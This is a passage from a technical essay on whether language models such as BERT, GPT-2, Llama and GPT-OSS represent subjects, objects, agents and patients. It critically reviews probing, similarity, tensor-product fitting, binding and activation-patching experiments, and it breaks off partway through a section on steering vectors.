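### Classifying one noun at a time

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald trained a small neural network on each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects, using 864 of each from parsed sentences. They trained another on the vectors the models assign to words before adding any information about position or context.

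They used this last classifier to divide the nouns into two groups. A noun was typical if the classifier guessed its role correctly from the word alone, as it might for both nouns in "the chef chopped the onion". In "the onion chopped the chef", both would be atypical. The results for BERT were as follows, and GPT-2's were similar:

| What the classifier reads | Typical nouns | Atypical nouns |
|---|---|---|
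| word vectors without context | all correct, by definition | all wrong, by definition |
| early layers | high accuracy | low accuracy |
| later layers | high accuracy | high accuracy |
| any layer, with the words locally scrambled | fairly steady accuracy | close to chance |

Averaging over all nouns would have hidden the change between layers. Most nouns in ordinary text are typical, so the average is high even in the first layers, where the classifier is mostly recognising words that tend to be subjects. The average alone would make it look as if BERT already represents roles there.

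The researchers then swapped the subject and object in real sentences and applied the same classifiers, which labelled both the original and the swapped sentences accurately in the later layers. A classifier that used only the noun would give "onion" the same label in both sentences and score exactly 50%. One that also used the other words, but not their order, would do no better. The later layers must therefore contain some information about word order.

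That information could still be just a rough position, such as early or late in the sentence. To test this, Papadimitriou and her co-authors trained and tested classifiers on sentences in which they had moved words by up to two places. Accuracy on atypical nouns fell almost to chance, and they concluded that general position is not enough. But small moves can also change which noun comes before the verb. In "the chef chopped the onion", "chef" is the second word and "onion" the fifth, so moving each two places toward the other puts "onion" before "chef". The result is therefore evidence against a rule based on rough position, but not against the rule that the noun before the verb is the subject.

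That rule also works in the passive, since "the onion" is the subject of "the onion was chopped by the chef", but there it doesn't identify the agent. These classifiers are therefore good evidence that the models represent grammatical subjects and objects, and weaker evidence that they represent agents and patients.

The difference is clearest in GPT-2, where a noun's hidden state can't reflect the words that follow it. If a classifier labels "onion" as a subject in "the onion chopped the chef", the state must reflect how likely a noun in that position is to be a subject.

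### What a classifier can learn by itself

Training a classifier raises another problem, because it may learn the answers from the labels. If "chef" is always a subject in the training data, the classifier only needs to recognise the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

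selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo with two tasks, naming a word's part of speech and finding the word it depends on. They used a linear probe, a bilinear probe that multiplies components of two words' states, and probes that pass the states through a layer of 10 or 1,000 intermediate units.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
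|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| part of speech, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| part of speech, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| dependency, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one also learns nearly all the random labels. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. On dependencies, the larger probe learns the random task slightly better than the real one.

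Judging probes by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the hidden states, which penalises a probe that has to memorise them. With this measure, the experimenter doesn't need to search for a probe of the right size.

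A more serious limitation for role experiments is that selectivity detects only whether a probe has memorised words. A probe that detects only whether a noun is animate would label most subjects and objects in ordinary text correctly, because people act on things more often than the reverse. It would fail the control task, since the random labels have nothing to do with animacy. It would therefore have high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but it would still score 50% on swapped sentences.

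Swapped sentences are therefore the better check for shortcuts based on individual words, because the same noun needs both labels. They don't rule out a shortcut based on position, but another control can test for that. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control with probes that predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model solve a task. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state comes. One control shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

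For roles, the experimenter would shuffle the labels "agent" and "patient" among nouns in the same position. If every sentence were active, all the first nouns would be agents, so shuffling would change nothing and the probe would do no better than its control. This would correctly show that position was enough to solve the task. With equal numbers of active and passive sentences, the control's accuracy would drop to chance, and any advantage the probe had over it would have to come from something other than position.

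### Similarity between whole sentences

Denning and colleagues did test agents and patients across different wordings. They wrote 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly be the agent, and made four new versions of each. They gave all of them to BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They represented each whole sentence by the hidden state at the full stop, or for BERT, at a marker at the start of the input. They measured similarity as the cosine between two states, after rescaling each component so that a few large ones would not dominate.

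They also showed pairs of sentences to 120 people, who rated their similarity from 1 to 100. The table ranks each version by its similarity to the original:

| Version of "the lawyer saved the author" | Same agent and patient? | Rank in all four models | Rank for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the author saved the lawyer" | no | 1 | joint 3 |
| "the author was saved by the lawyer" | yes | 2 | joint 1 |
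| "the attorney rescued the writer" | yes | 3 | joint 1 |
| "the attorney was rescued by the writer" | no | 4 | joint 3 |

People grouped the sentences by who saved whom. They gave the passive paraphrase about the same rating as the version with synonyms, and rated both well above the swapped sentence. In every model, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive paraphrase was. This was also true of most individual sentences. Of the four models, Llama 2 had the lowest share of sentences that followed this pattern (95% confidence interval 77–91%), while the interval for BERT was 95–100%. The model results are for the last layer, but Denning and colleagues found the same pattern in the other layers.

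They concluded that syntax affects the models' representations more than roles do, but shared words could also explain the result. The swapped sentence has the same words as the original, whereas the passive adds "was" and "by", so a bag-of-words comparison would also rank the swapped sentence closest to the original. The version with synonyms suggests that words matter a great deal. It keeps the syntax and the roles, yet in every model it was farther from the original than the passive paraphrase. The experiment shows that roles don't dominate similarity in these models, but it doesn't establish that syntax does.

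### Twelve structures

The second experiment allows a fairer comparison. Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences about one person giving something to another. Each set has 12 grammatical structures, such as "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and each structure appears once with the man as the giver and once with the woman. Reversing the roles does not change the words, so pairs with the same roles can be compared with pairs with opposite roles at the same level of grammatical difference.

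The researchers described each sentence structure by three features, such as active or passive. When two sentences differed in one feature, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon had more similar hidden states if the roles were the same. BERT showed no clear difference. When two or three features differed, no model showed the expected effect, and GPT-2's states were more similar if the roles were opposite. When no feature differed, pairs with opposite roles were more similar in all four models. But this comparison isn't balanced, because the group seems to include pairs with exactly the same structure, which always have opposite roles.

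People gave higher similarity ratings to pairs with the same roles at all three levels of difference. For pairs differing in one or two features, 70.3% of participants gave the higher rating to the pair with the same roles. Denning and colleagues used this figure as a stand-in for human accuracy. It probably understates how well people can identify roles, since participants weren't asked who gave the milk to whom.

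Roles might affect only a small part of a hidden state, too little to change its overall similarity to others. The researchers therefore trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same roles, using the difference between their hidden states as input. They trained each classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

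Accuracy was often reliably above chance, but mostly below 0.6. It was highest in GPT-2's fifth layer, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667. Results for that layer ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on the choice of test structures, and more than a third were at or below chance.

Subtracting the states can make the task much harder than finding the agent in a single sentence. Suppose each state contains a number r that is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. There are four possible pairs:

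| Giver in the first sentence | Giver in the second sentence | Same roles? | Difference in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | yes | 0 |
| woman | woman | yes | 0 |
| man | woman | no | 2 |
| woman | man | no | −2 |

A linear classifier's score for 0 is halfway between its scores for 2 and −2, so no threshold can separate 0 from both, and the classifier can label at most three of the four pairs correctly. If the two kinds of opposite pair are equally common, giving r any weight does not help the support vector machine the researchers trained. Its accuracy could therefore be as low as 50%, even though r identifies the giver in every sentence. Squaring the difference would solve the problem, because the values would be 0, 0, 4 and 4.

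Denning and colleagues also gave the classifier both states side by side, but the limit remains because a linear classifier would still only add a contribution from each sentence.

This cannot explain all the results. An accuracy of 0.995 would be impossible if the two kinds of opposite pair had been evenly mixed, so the order of subtraction must have been consistent enough for the classifier to use the roles in at least some structures. The classifier's failure on other structures is some evidence that these models don't record roles in the same way for all 12, but much weaker evidence that they don't record roles at all.

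### Roles in BERT's attention

The researchers also trained classifiers on the attention weights between the verb and the nouns for each of BERT's 144 attention heads. The best head, in layer 11, reached an accuracy of 0.79, which hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the two sentences. In most structures, this head gave more attention from the verb to the agent than to the patient, whichever was the grammatical subject.

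Comparing 0.79 for attention with less than 0.6 for most hidden states is not quite fair. To extract the attention weights, the researchers first located the subject, the verb and the two objects in each sentence, and they kept the weights between them separate. The hidden-state classifier received only one vector for the whole sentence. The head's score of 0.79 also doesn't mean that it is better than people, who scored 0.703, because of how the human figure was obtained.

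The result does show that BERT computes something closely related to roles, and it suggests looking for them in the verb's hidden state. If a head brings information from the agent to the verb, that state should receive it, whether or not the information ever reaches the marker at the start of the sentence.

The same applies to the other three models. If a later prediction depends on who the giver is, a model can use attention to retrieve that from the earlier words, so it doesn't have to copy everything into the hidden state at the full stop.

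### Similar states can differ in role

Low influence on similarity and perfect readability are compatible. In an invented example, let a sentence's state have three components, for its topic, its grammar and its roles:

| Sentence | State | Cosine with the first |
|---|---|---|
| "the lawyer saved the author" | (5, 3, 1) | 1 |
| "the author saved the lawyer" | (5, 3, −1) | 33/35 ≈ 0.94 |
| "the author was saved by the lawyer" | (5, −3, 1) | 17/35 ≈ 0.49 |

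As in the first experiment, the swapped sentence is far closer to the original than the passive is. But a linear probe that reads only the third component identifies the agent every time. In a real model, that component could be a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional Llama 2 hidden state. Denning and colleagues' similarity results therefore show how much roles contribute to the whole state, not whether a model could recover them from it.

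*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, August 2026) gives a newer example of the same gap. It compares the states of the same word in two contexts, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" as a place for money. In Llama 3.2 3B, the typical cosine distance between the two states (1 minus the cosine) rose from 0.48 in the early layers to 0.55 in the middle ones, then returned to 0.48 in the late layers. Meanwhile, the model's predictions for the next word grew further apart. Swapping the late-layer states also swapped almost all of the model's top ten predictions, so the remaining differences between the states still determined most of those predictions.

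As a control, the researchers measured the same distances in swapped sentences, for instance between "cat" in "the cat chased the mouse" and in "the mouse chased the cat":

| Layers | Two meanings of one word | Same noun in swapped sentences |
|---|---|---|
| early | 0.483 | 0.113 |
| middle | 0.546 | 0.223 |
| late | 0.482 | 0.190 |

Swapping subject and object changes the noun's state, but less than a change of meaning does. The table can't show how much of that change is due to roles, because "cat" comes first in one sentence and last in the other. The extra words before it would affect its state even if the model ignored who chased whom. The researchers also didn't measure how the swap affected predictions, so the finding about small but important differences applies directly only to ambiguous words.

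The age of the models also limits these results. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and the versions Denning and colleagues used have only 110 and 117 million parameters. Llama 2 and Persimmon date from 2023. All four were trained only to predict words, because the researchers excluded models further trained on human preferences. Roles were no clearer in the two larger models than in the smaller ones, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and none resembles the systems people now use.

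A simpler test would decode the agent from the hidden states of one sentence at a time, at several tokens, using equal numbers of active and passive sentences. Experiments from 2026, described in a later section, run a similar test on newer models and decode roles almost perfectly. But a probe that succeeds on familiar nouns may have learned each noun's two roles separately, and could fail on a noun that appeared only as a patient in its training data.

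## Testing whether roles combine with new words

A probe can identify every subject correctly even if the model stores "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated items, because a probe trained on both would learn each one separately. To test whether the two items have anything in common, experimenters fit a description of the hidden states to sentences in which "scientist" is never the subject, then apply it to sentences in which it is.

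The invented vectors from the first section show why this works. The cat is (2, 1), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1). In a tensor product code, the cat as patient is a table with the columns (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The experimenter can learn the two role vectors from other nouns, and then work out that the cat as agent must have the columns (2, 1) and (2, 1) without having seen it. If the model stored the cat as agent and the cat as patient separately, the table for one would not help predict the table for the other.

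### Fitting a formula to the hidden states

McCoy and colleagues run this test with a method they call DISCOVER, which has three steps.

1. Choose the fillers and roles for each input. "The spy helped the poet", for example, has the spy as subject, "helped" as verb and the poet as object.
2. Fit the tensor product formula, W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, to the model's hidden states. The fitting adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the squared difference between the formula's output and the hidden state as small as possible.
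3. Put the formula's output in place of the hidden state and count how often the rest of the network still produces a completely correct answer.

They first tried it on small recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When the roles gave each letter's position counted from both ends, the formula preserved at least 99.98% of the answers in all ten networks. The approximation was poor when the roles counted from the left alone, or when every letter had the same role, which reduces the formula to a bag of constituents. But the bag of constituents worked reasonably well when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, where their original order doesn't matter.

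These controls matter because a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers might fit anything. Another scheme, which defined each letter's role by its neighbours, had 729 roles but still did worse than counting positions from both ends, which had 21.

### Seven language models

The researchers then applied DISCOVER to Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They took the hidden state at the full stop from five layers of each model. The simplest sentences had the form "The spy helped the poet", with 80 occupations and 16 verbs in every combination.

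The state at a full stop can't be scored directly as right or wrong, so the researchers trained a separate network to write out the whole sentence from that one state. The network reproduced every simple test sentence, for every model and layer. It did equally well when they gave it the formula's output instead, with subject, verb and object as the roles. The sentences include both "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain", so the network could not have reproduced them all without information about the order of the nouns.

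Denning and colleagues found that swapping two nouns hardly changed the state at the full stop. These results show that even such a small change can be enough to recover the nouns' order exactly, at least in the models tested here.

However, the subject of these simple sentences is always the second word, so "subject" might just mean "first noun". More complex sentences, such as passives and sentences with two clauses, can distinguish the two. For these, roles that counted positions from both ends gave a much better approximation than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained the separate network to write out a grammatical analysis instead of the words. They concluded that the full stop mainly records word order. It is therefore a poor place to look for a code that treats "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog was chased by the cat" alike.

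### Withholding a word from a role

A perfect fit on the simple sentences shows that the state behaves like a sum, with one term for each word in its role, but those terms could still be indivisible items. The sentences contain 96 different nouns and verbs, and the formula gives each a vector with 100 components, so all 96 vectors can be linearly independent. The three role vectors can be too. The tables for the 176 combinations of word and role are then also linearly independent, so the matrix W can map each one to any vector. The formula therefore doesn't require "scientist as subject" to resemble "scientist as object".

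McCoy and colleagues recognised that the formula can fit in this degenerate way, so they refitted it with some combinations of word and role left out. They compared the results with the best that a code could achieve if each combination were an indivisible item. Such a code can put all the familiar combinations in their correct places. This leaves n unfamiliar words and n empty places, with nothing to indicate which word goes where, so the chance of getting them all right is 1/n!.

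| Withheld combinations in the sentence | Best chance without shared structure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | about 17% |
| 4 | about 4% |

A useful test needs to withhold at least two combinations of word and role. If only one is withheld, even a perfect score doesn't show that roles combine with new words, because there is only one word left and one place to put it. Withholding two nouns from their places in a simple sentence leaves a choice between the sentence and its role-swapped version.

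The researchers used sentences with two clauses, such as "the spy helped the poet, and the chef called the baker", which let them withhold several combinations. In the middle layer of all seven language models, the formula did substantially better than the baseline. It also did substantially better than the baseline at approximating the small letter networks when several combinations were withheld, except for one type of network on one task, although some results varied a good deal between runs.

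The researchers added a penalty to the fitting because it helped with withheld combinations, presumably by discouraging solutions that treat each combination separately. They also ran DISCOVER on networks whose internal codes they already knew. It handled new combinations when the code was systematic and failed when it was not, which suggests that the penalty doesn't create structure that isn't in the model.

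The result is evidence against purely indivisible items. In effect, one linear rule converts a noun's contribution as object into its contribution as subject, and the rule also works for nouns that never appeared as subjects in the fitting data. However, all 80 nouns in the simple sentences are occupations, which make sense in either position, so the result doesn't show whether the rule would also work for "rock", which is rarely an agent.

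### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

The network that reads the full stop is separate from the language model, so its success doesn't show what the model itself uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on GPT-OSS. Three of its six tasks were about grammar: turning an active sentence into a passive, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a statement into a question. GPT-OSS's own accuracy was 94% on the passives and above 96% on the other two grammar tasks.

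This time they fitted a formula for each of 25 layers and used it to replace the states of all the input tokens, except for wording that was the same in every prompt. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the replacement states. In the best version of the formula, they assumed that each token's state contains that token and all the earlier ones, and they used pairs of positions as roles. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the state at "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". With these roles, accuracy stayed close to the model's own on all six tasks, with the largest shortfall, 2.36%, in arithmetic. Grammatical roles fitted better than word positions here, whereas word positions had fitted better at the full stop.

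The formula also makes it possible to edit part of a state. Take the edit that moves "clever" to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". Write T(w, r) for what the formula says a word w contributes in role r. At "lawyer", the edit is

new state = old state − T(clever, subject adjective) + T(clever, object adjective),

with each role in the version recorded at the object noun. The states at "doctor" and "helped" need changing too. In "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", both words come before "clever", so their states should contain no trace of it. The researchers edited every state that the formula predicted would differ between the two sentences.

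GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks. Moving an adjective in the tense task worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8%, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

The researchers also tried editing only the states of the words they wanted to change. This worked almost as well as the full edit when they replaced one word with another, but much less well when they changed a word's role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word and to spread information about its role over several tokens. Testing only one token could therefore underestimate what the model represents about roles.

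Moving "clever" changes who is clever, but the doctor still helps the lawyer. Exchanging two numbers in an arithmetic expression is closer to a role swap, and it worked 97.8% of the time. The next section describes experiments that steer the roles of the nouns.

The results for withheld combinations were less uniform in GPT-OSS. On five of the six tasks, including all three about grammar, the formula did substantially better than the baseline when several combinations were withheld. Arithmetic was the exception. The formula fitted it well when nothing was withheld, and the edits worked, but there was no good evidence of recombination.

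### What a close fit leaves open

The formula uses the sentence itself, which the language model's state may not fully preserve. The separate network reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the states in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the formula's approximations of those states. McCoy and colleagues think the model's states follow the tensor product pattern imperfectly, and that the formula provides a cleaner version of it. They connect this with Smolensky's view that neural networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them.

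That explanation is plausible, because the fitting could find the pattern only if it was present on average over many sentences. But the model may have lost track of a word in a particular sentence, and the formula still includes it because the experimenter supplied the correct words and roles. The 96% therefore measures how well the pattern works in general, and overstates how reliably the model records any one sentence.

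Choosing the roles raises a similar problem. If a model recorded only positions counted from the left, a formula that counted from both ends could still fit it perfectly, because the count from the right could be given no effect. McCoy and colleagues say that a successful fit does not show that the model has all the distinctions in the formula. To show that it does, one would have to remove distinctions from the formula until the fit got worse.

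In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested the formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. For GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo2-13B, it explained over 60% of the variation in the state at the full stop. For three models designed to represent a whole text as a single vector, it explained over 90%.

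Zhang and McCoy also argue that the formula accounts for results obtained by other methods. One is analogy by subtraction. Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" should shift the state by the same amount whatever the verb and object are, because the other terms cancel. In ModernBERT, the shifts for analogous pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the shift the formula predicted. They also used unbinding to derive linear probes from the formula, and these performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

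Both findings are expected if states are sums of terms for words in their roles, but they add limited support for recombination because they don't show that "actor" as subject and "actor" as object share anything. Even if actor-as-subject and linguist-as-subject were indivisible items, replacing one with the other would still shift the sum by a constant amount, and a linear probe could still identify the subject. The evidence for a shared component still comes from the test with withheld combinations.

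The unexplained variation may also matter for how models represent truth. A sum with one term each for the subject, the verb and the object is a position-marked code, which cannot produce the common truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found for "larger" and "smaller" in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. That model's states must therefore contain something the sum leaves out. The formula's success with spies and poets is compatible with this, since a model that reads "the spy helped the poet" cannot check whether it is true.

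### Binding a name to an attribute

Other researchers have studied how a model keeps track of several facts in one passage, such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that models use binding IDs. On this account, the state at "Alice" is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector that marks which pair it belongs to. The state at "Laos" contains a matching mark, while "Bob" and "Peru" share a different one. A model can then find where Alice lives by finding the country whose mark matches hers.

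The marks seem to depend largely on order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a small set of directions in the hidden states mainly encodes the order in which things appear and determines which attribute the model binds to which entity. So the model matches Alice with Laos at least partly because Alice is the first entity mentioned and Laos is the first attribute. They note that they did not analyse how the relation affects the marks, and that they tested only whether the model could find the attribute given the entity, not the reverse.

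*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used the marks to read whole claims from the hidden states of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method aims to produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

1. Four linear probes examine each token's state at layer 20 of 40. One detects names, one countries, one occupations and one foods. Each probe has a vector for every possible value, which is the average state for that value minus the average over all values. If no vector matches the state well enough, the probe reports nothing.
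2. A separate calculation finds the part of the hidden state that contains the marks, and gives every pair of tokens a score for how closely their marks match.
3. For each country, occupation or food, the method selects the name with the highest score and outputs the pair as a claim.

The training passages were simple templates, each with six facts about two people. For the tests, another language model rewrote such passages as short stories and translated them into Spanish. Feng and colleagues scored the results with the Jaccard index, which is the number of claims that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the probes swapped the two people's countries but got the other four facts right, four claims would be right, two wrong and two missing, for a score of 4/8, or 0.5. On the stories and translations, the scores were within 10% of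 those from questioning the model directly.

A score that high requires binding, because the list of names and attributes is the same whichever person has which job. But there are two ways to rearrange the words of a passage, and the test covers only one of them:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| which of two fillers goes with which person | "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." | "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." |
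| the direction of the relation | "Greg taught Laura." | "Laura taught Greg." |

The first change exchanges two fillers of the same role, since "nurse" and "physicist" are both occupations. The second is a role swap, which the propositional probes cannot represent. They infer the relation from the type of attribute, so a country always produces LivesIn and an occupation always produces WorksAs, with the person as the first argument. They cannot output WorksAs(nurse, Greg), but no passage would require them to. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism, that the subject and object of these claims cannot change places.

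Even with "taught" added to the list of relations, the method would need a further step to find out who taught whom. Both names would come from the same probe, so a high score for the pair would indicate only that Greg and Laura belong together.

### A grid of entities and relations

A later account of binding includes the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied longer passages that state several facts about each entity. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Entities and relations are numbered in order of first mention, so Sean is entity 1, Jose is entity 2, place of origin is relation 1 and place of residence is relation 2. Berlin, as Jose's place of residence, therefore belongs in cell [2, 2].

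The researchers tried to predict these two numbers from the hidden states of the place names at layer 15, using a regression method that finds the few directions most useful for the prediction. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a small number of directions gave a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the states along the two most useful directions, the points formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

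Such a grid is what one would expect if the two numbers combine freely. If it is regular, the step from relation 1 to relation 2 is the same for Jose as for Sean, and three corners predict the fourth:

cell [2, 2] = cell [2, 1] + cell [1, 2] − cell [1, 1]

A description fitted without any examples from cell [2, 2] should then still work for that cell. The grid in the plots is only approximate, so withholding a cell would be a better test than judging the shape by eye.

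The models also use these directions. Dai and colleagues gave a model the passage followed by a question of the form "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so it had to infer the relation from the example. Pushing the states of the place names along the grid's directions sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while pushing them along random directions had little or no effect. When the researchers shifted the relation number of the question's example by one, the model's score for the original answer fell and its score for the answer in the neighbouring cell rose.

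This is stronger evidence than binding IDs alone provide, since the model has to distinguish where Jose was born from where he lives. But the numbers record the order of mention, not what the relation is. If "Simon chased Ruby" and "Simon was chased by Ruby" each appear on their own, then in both Simon is entity 1, the relation is relation 1, and Ruby belongs in cell [1, 1]. The two sentences make opposite claims about who chased whom, so the model must record the direction outside these numbers.

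### Systematic representations and systematic behaviour

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity was about the structure of mental representations. Vegner and colleagues point out that most later tests instead measure whether a system gives correct outputs for new combinations. They call this behavioural systematicity, and they call the structure of the system's internal states representational systematicity. A test can find one without the other, and a system may have only one.

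DISCOVER tests the language model's representations. McCoy and colleagues withheld "scientist" as a subject only from the formula. The language model had already been trained, presumably on many sentences with scientists as subjects. Success therefore shows that the model's code for a familiar combination follows a general pattern, but not that the model could handle a word it had never been trained on in that position.

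Networks trained from scratch often do badly when a word appears in a role it never had during training. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks learned to convert sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject during training, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for the combinations it encounters. They compare this with word2vec, an older method that stores a separate vector for each word in a table. These vectors are said to obey king − man + woman ≈ queen, but if the training text had never included "queen", training could not have moved its vector to the right place.

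Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems generated from several hidden variables. The researchers could decode those variables from the transformer's internal states, but it still failed on new kinds of problem because it did not use them. It succeeded after the researchers added a second network that received the decoded variables directly.

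The design of a test can also cause wrong answers. In a revised version of Kim and Linzen's dataset, researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the required outputs and made other changes that didn't affect the meanings. The same models then did much better on new sentence structures. Conversely, networks can do well on some tests of recombination with simple tricks that don't require systematic representations.

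Vegner and colleagues rate how demanding a behavioural test is using three levels of systematicity that Hadley proposed in 1994. A system with weak systematicity can understand "Mary loves John" if its training included other sentences with Mary as a subject and John as an object. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires the system to understand a word in a grammatical position where the word never appeared in training. A role swap with common nouns requires only the weak level, because a large language model's training data almost certainly includes "cat" and "dog" as both subjects and objects.

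Testing the strong level requires knowing what was in the training data, and outside researchers seldom know this for large models. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims about the strong level may have to be limited to models trained for the purpose. In such an experiment, a researcher could remove every sentence with "scientist" as a subject from the training text, train a model on the rest, and then ask it who helped whom in "the scientist helped the poet" and its swapped version. Running DISCOVER on the same model would help show whether a wrong answer came from the code for "scientist" as a subject or from how the model used that code.

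## Testing whether the model uses the role information

A probe can find a representation of who treated whom that the model doesn't use when it answers. To test whether the model uses the representation, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the answers change to match.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a truth probe to show the difference between information a probe can decode and information the model uses. The researchers broke hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state with a few active features from a large set, and then removed some of those features. Removing features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction.

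### Copying a hidden state

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, as Marks and Tegmark did with their prompts about Chicago and Toronto. According to *PatchLens* (2026), if the answer moves towards that of the other run, the copied state was enough to carry the difference between the runs, and if it doesn't move, the relevant information was elsewhere.

To test roles, the prompts could be "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor", each followed by "Who treated someone? The". But a whole hidden state carries much more than roles, so copying the state at the last noun from one prompt to the other also replaces information about one word with information about another. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) acknowledges this limit in an experiment on repeated names, where copying the whole state could not show whether the effect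 came from the word's identity, its repetition or some other feature.

Copying the state at the full stop avoids the change of word, but that state also records word order. Passive sentences provide the control. Suppose the experimenter copies full-stop states into "The doctor treated the lawyer", for which the model answers "doctor":

| Copied from | Answer if the state carries only noun order | Answer if it carries roles |
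|---|---|---|
| "The lawyer treated the doctor" | moves to "lawyer" | moves to "lawyer" |
| "The lawyer was treated by the doctor" | moves to "lawyer" | stays "doctor" |
| "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" | stays "doctor" | moves to "lawyer" |

The swapped active sentence cannot distinguish between the two explanations, although it is the obvious choice for the second prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of second prompt determines what a patching experiment measures. In its multiple-choice tests, one version of this prompt changed the symbol of the correct option and another changed the option's content.

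The effect of copying states also depends on the layer. Zhang and McCoy gave OLMo-2-13B the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and copied in states from a prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor". Copying changed the answer at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. In late layers, the final token's state may simply contain the answer. To check, an experimenter could copy from "The doctor treated the lawyer. Who was treated? The", where the answer is also "lawyer" but the lawyer is the one treated. If this changes the answer as much as copying from a prompt where the lawyer is the agent, the state carried the word "lawyer" and not the lawyer's role as agent.

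Disrupting the model's state alone can also change an answer, so *Copying Before Suppression* includes an edit that does this without adding anything from another prompt.

### Pushing along a direction

Instead of replacing the whole state, an experimenter can add a vector to it:

h ← h + s · c · r

Here r is a vector of length 1 that represents the role, c is the strength of the push, and s is 1 to push towards agent or −1 to push towards patient. The simplest choice for r is a noun's average state as agent minus its average state as patient, scaled to length 1.

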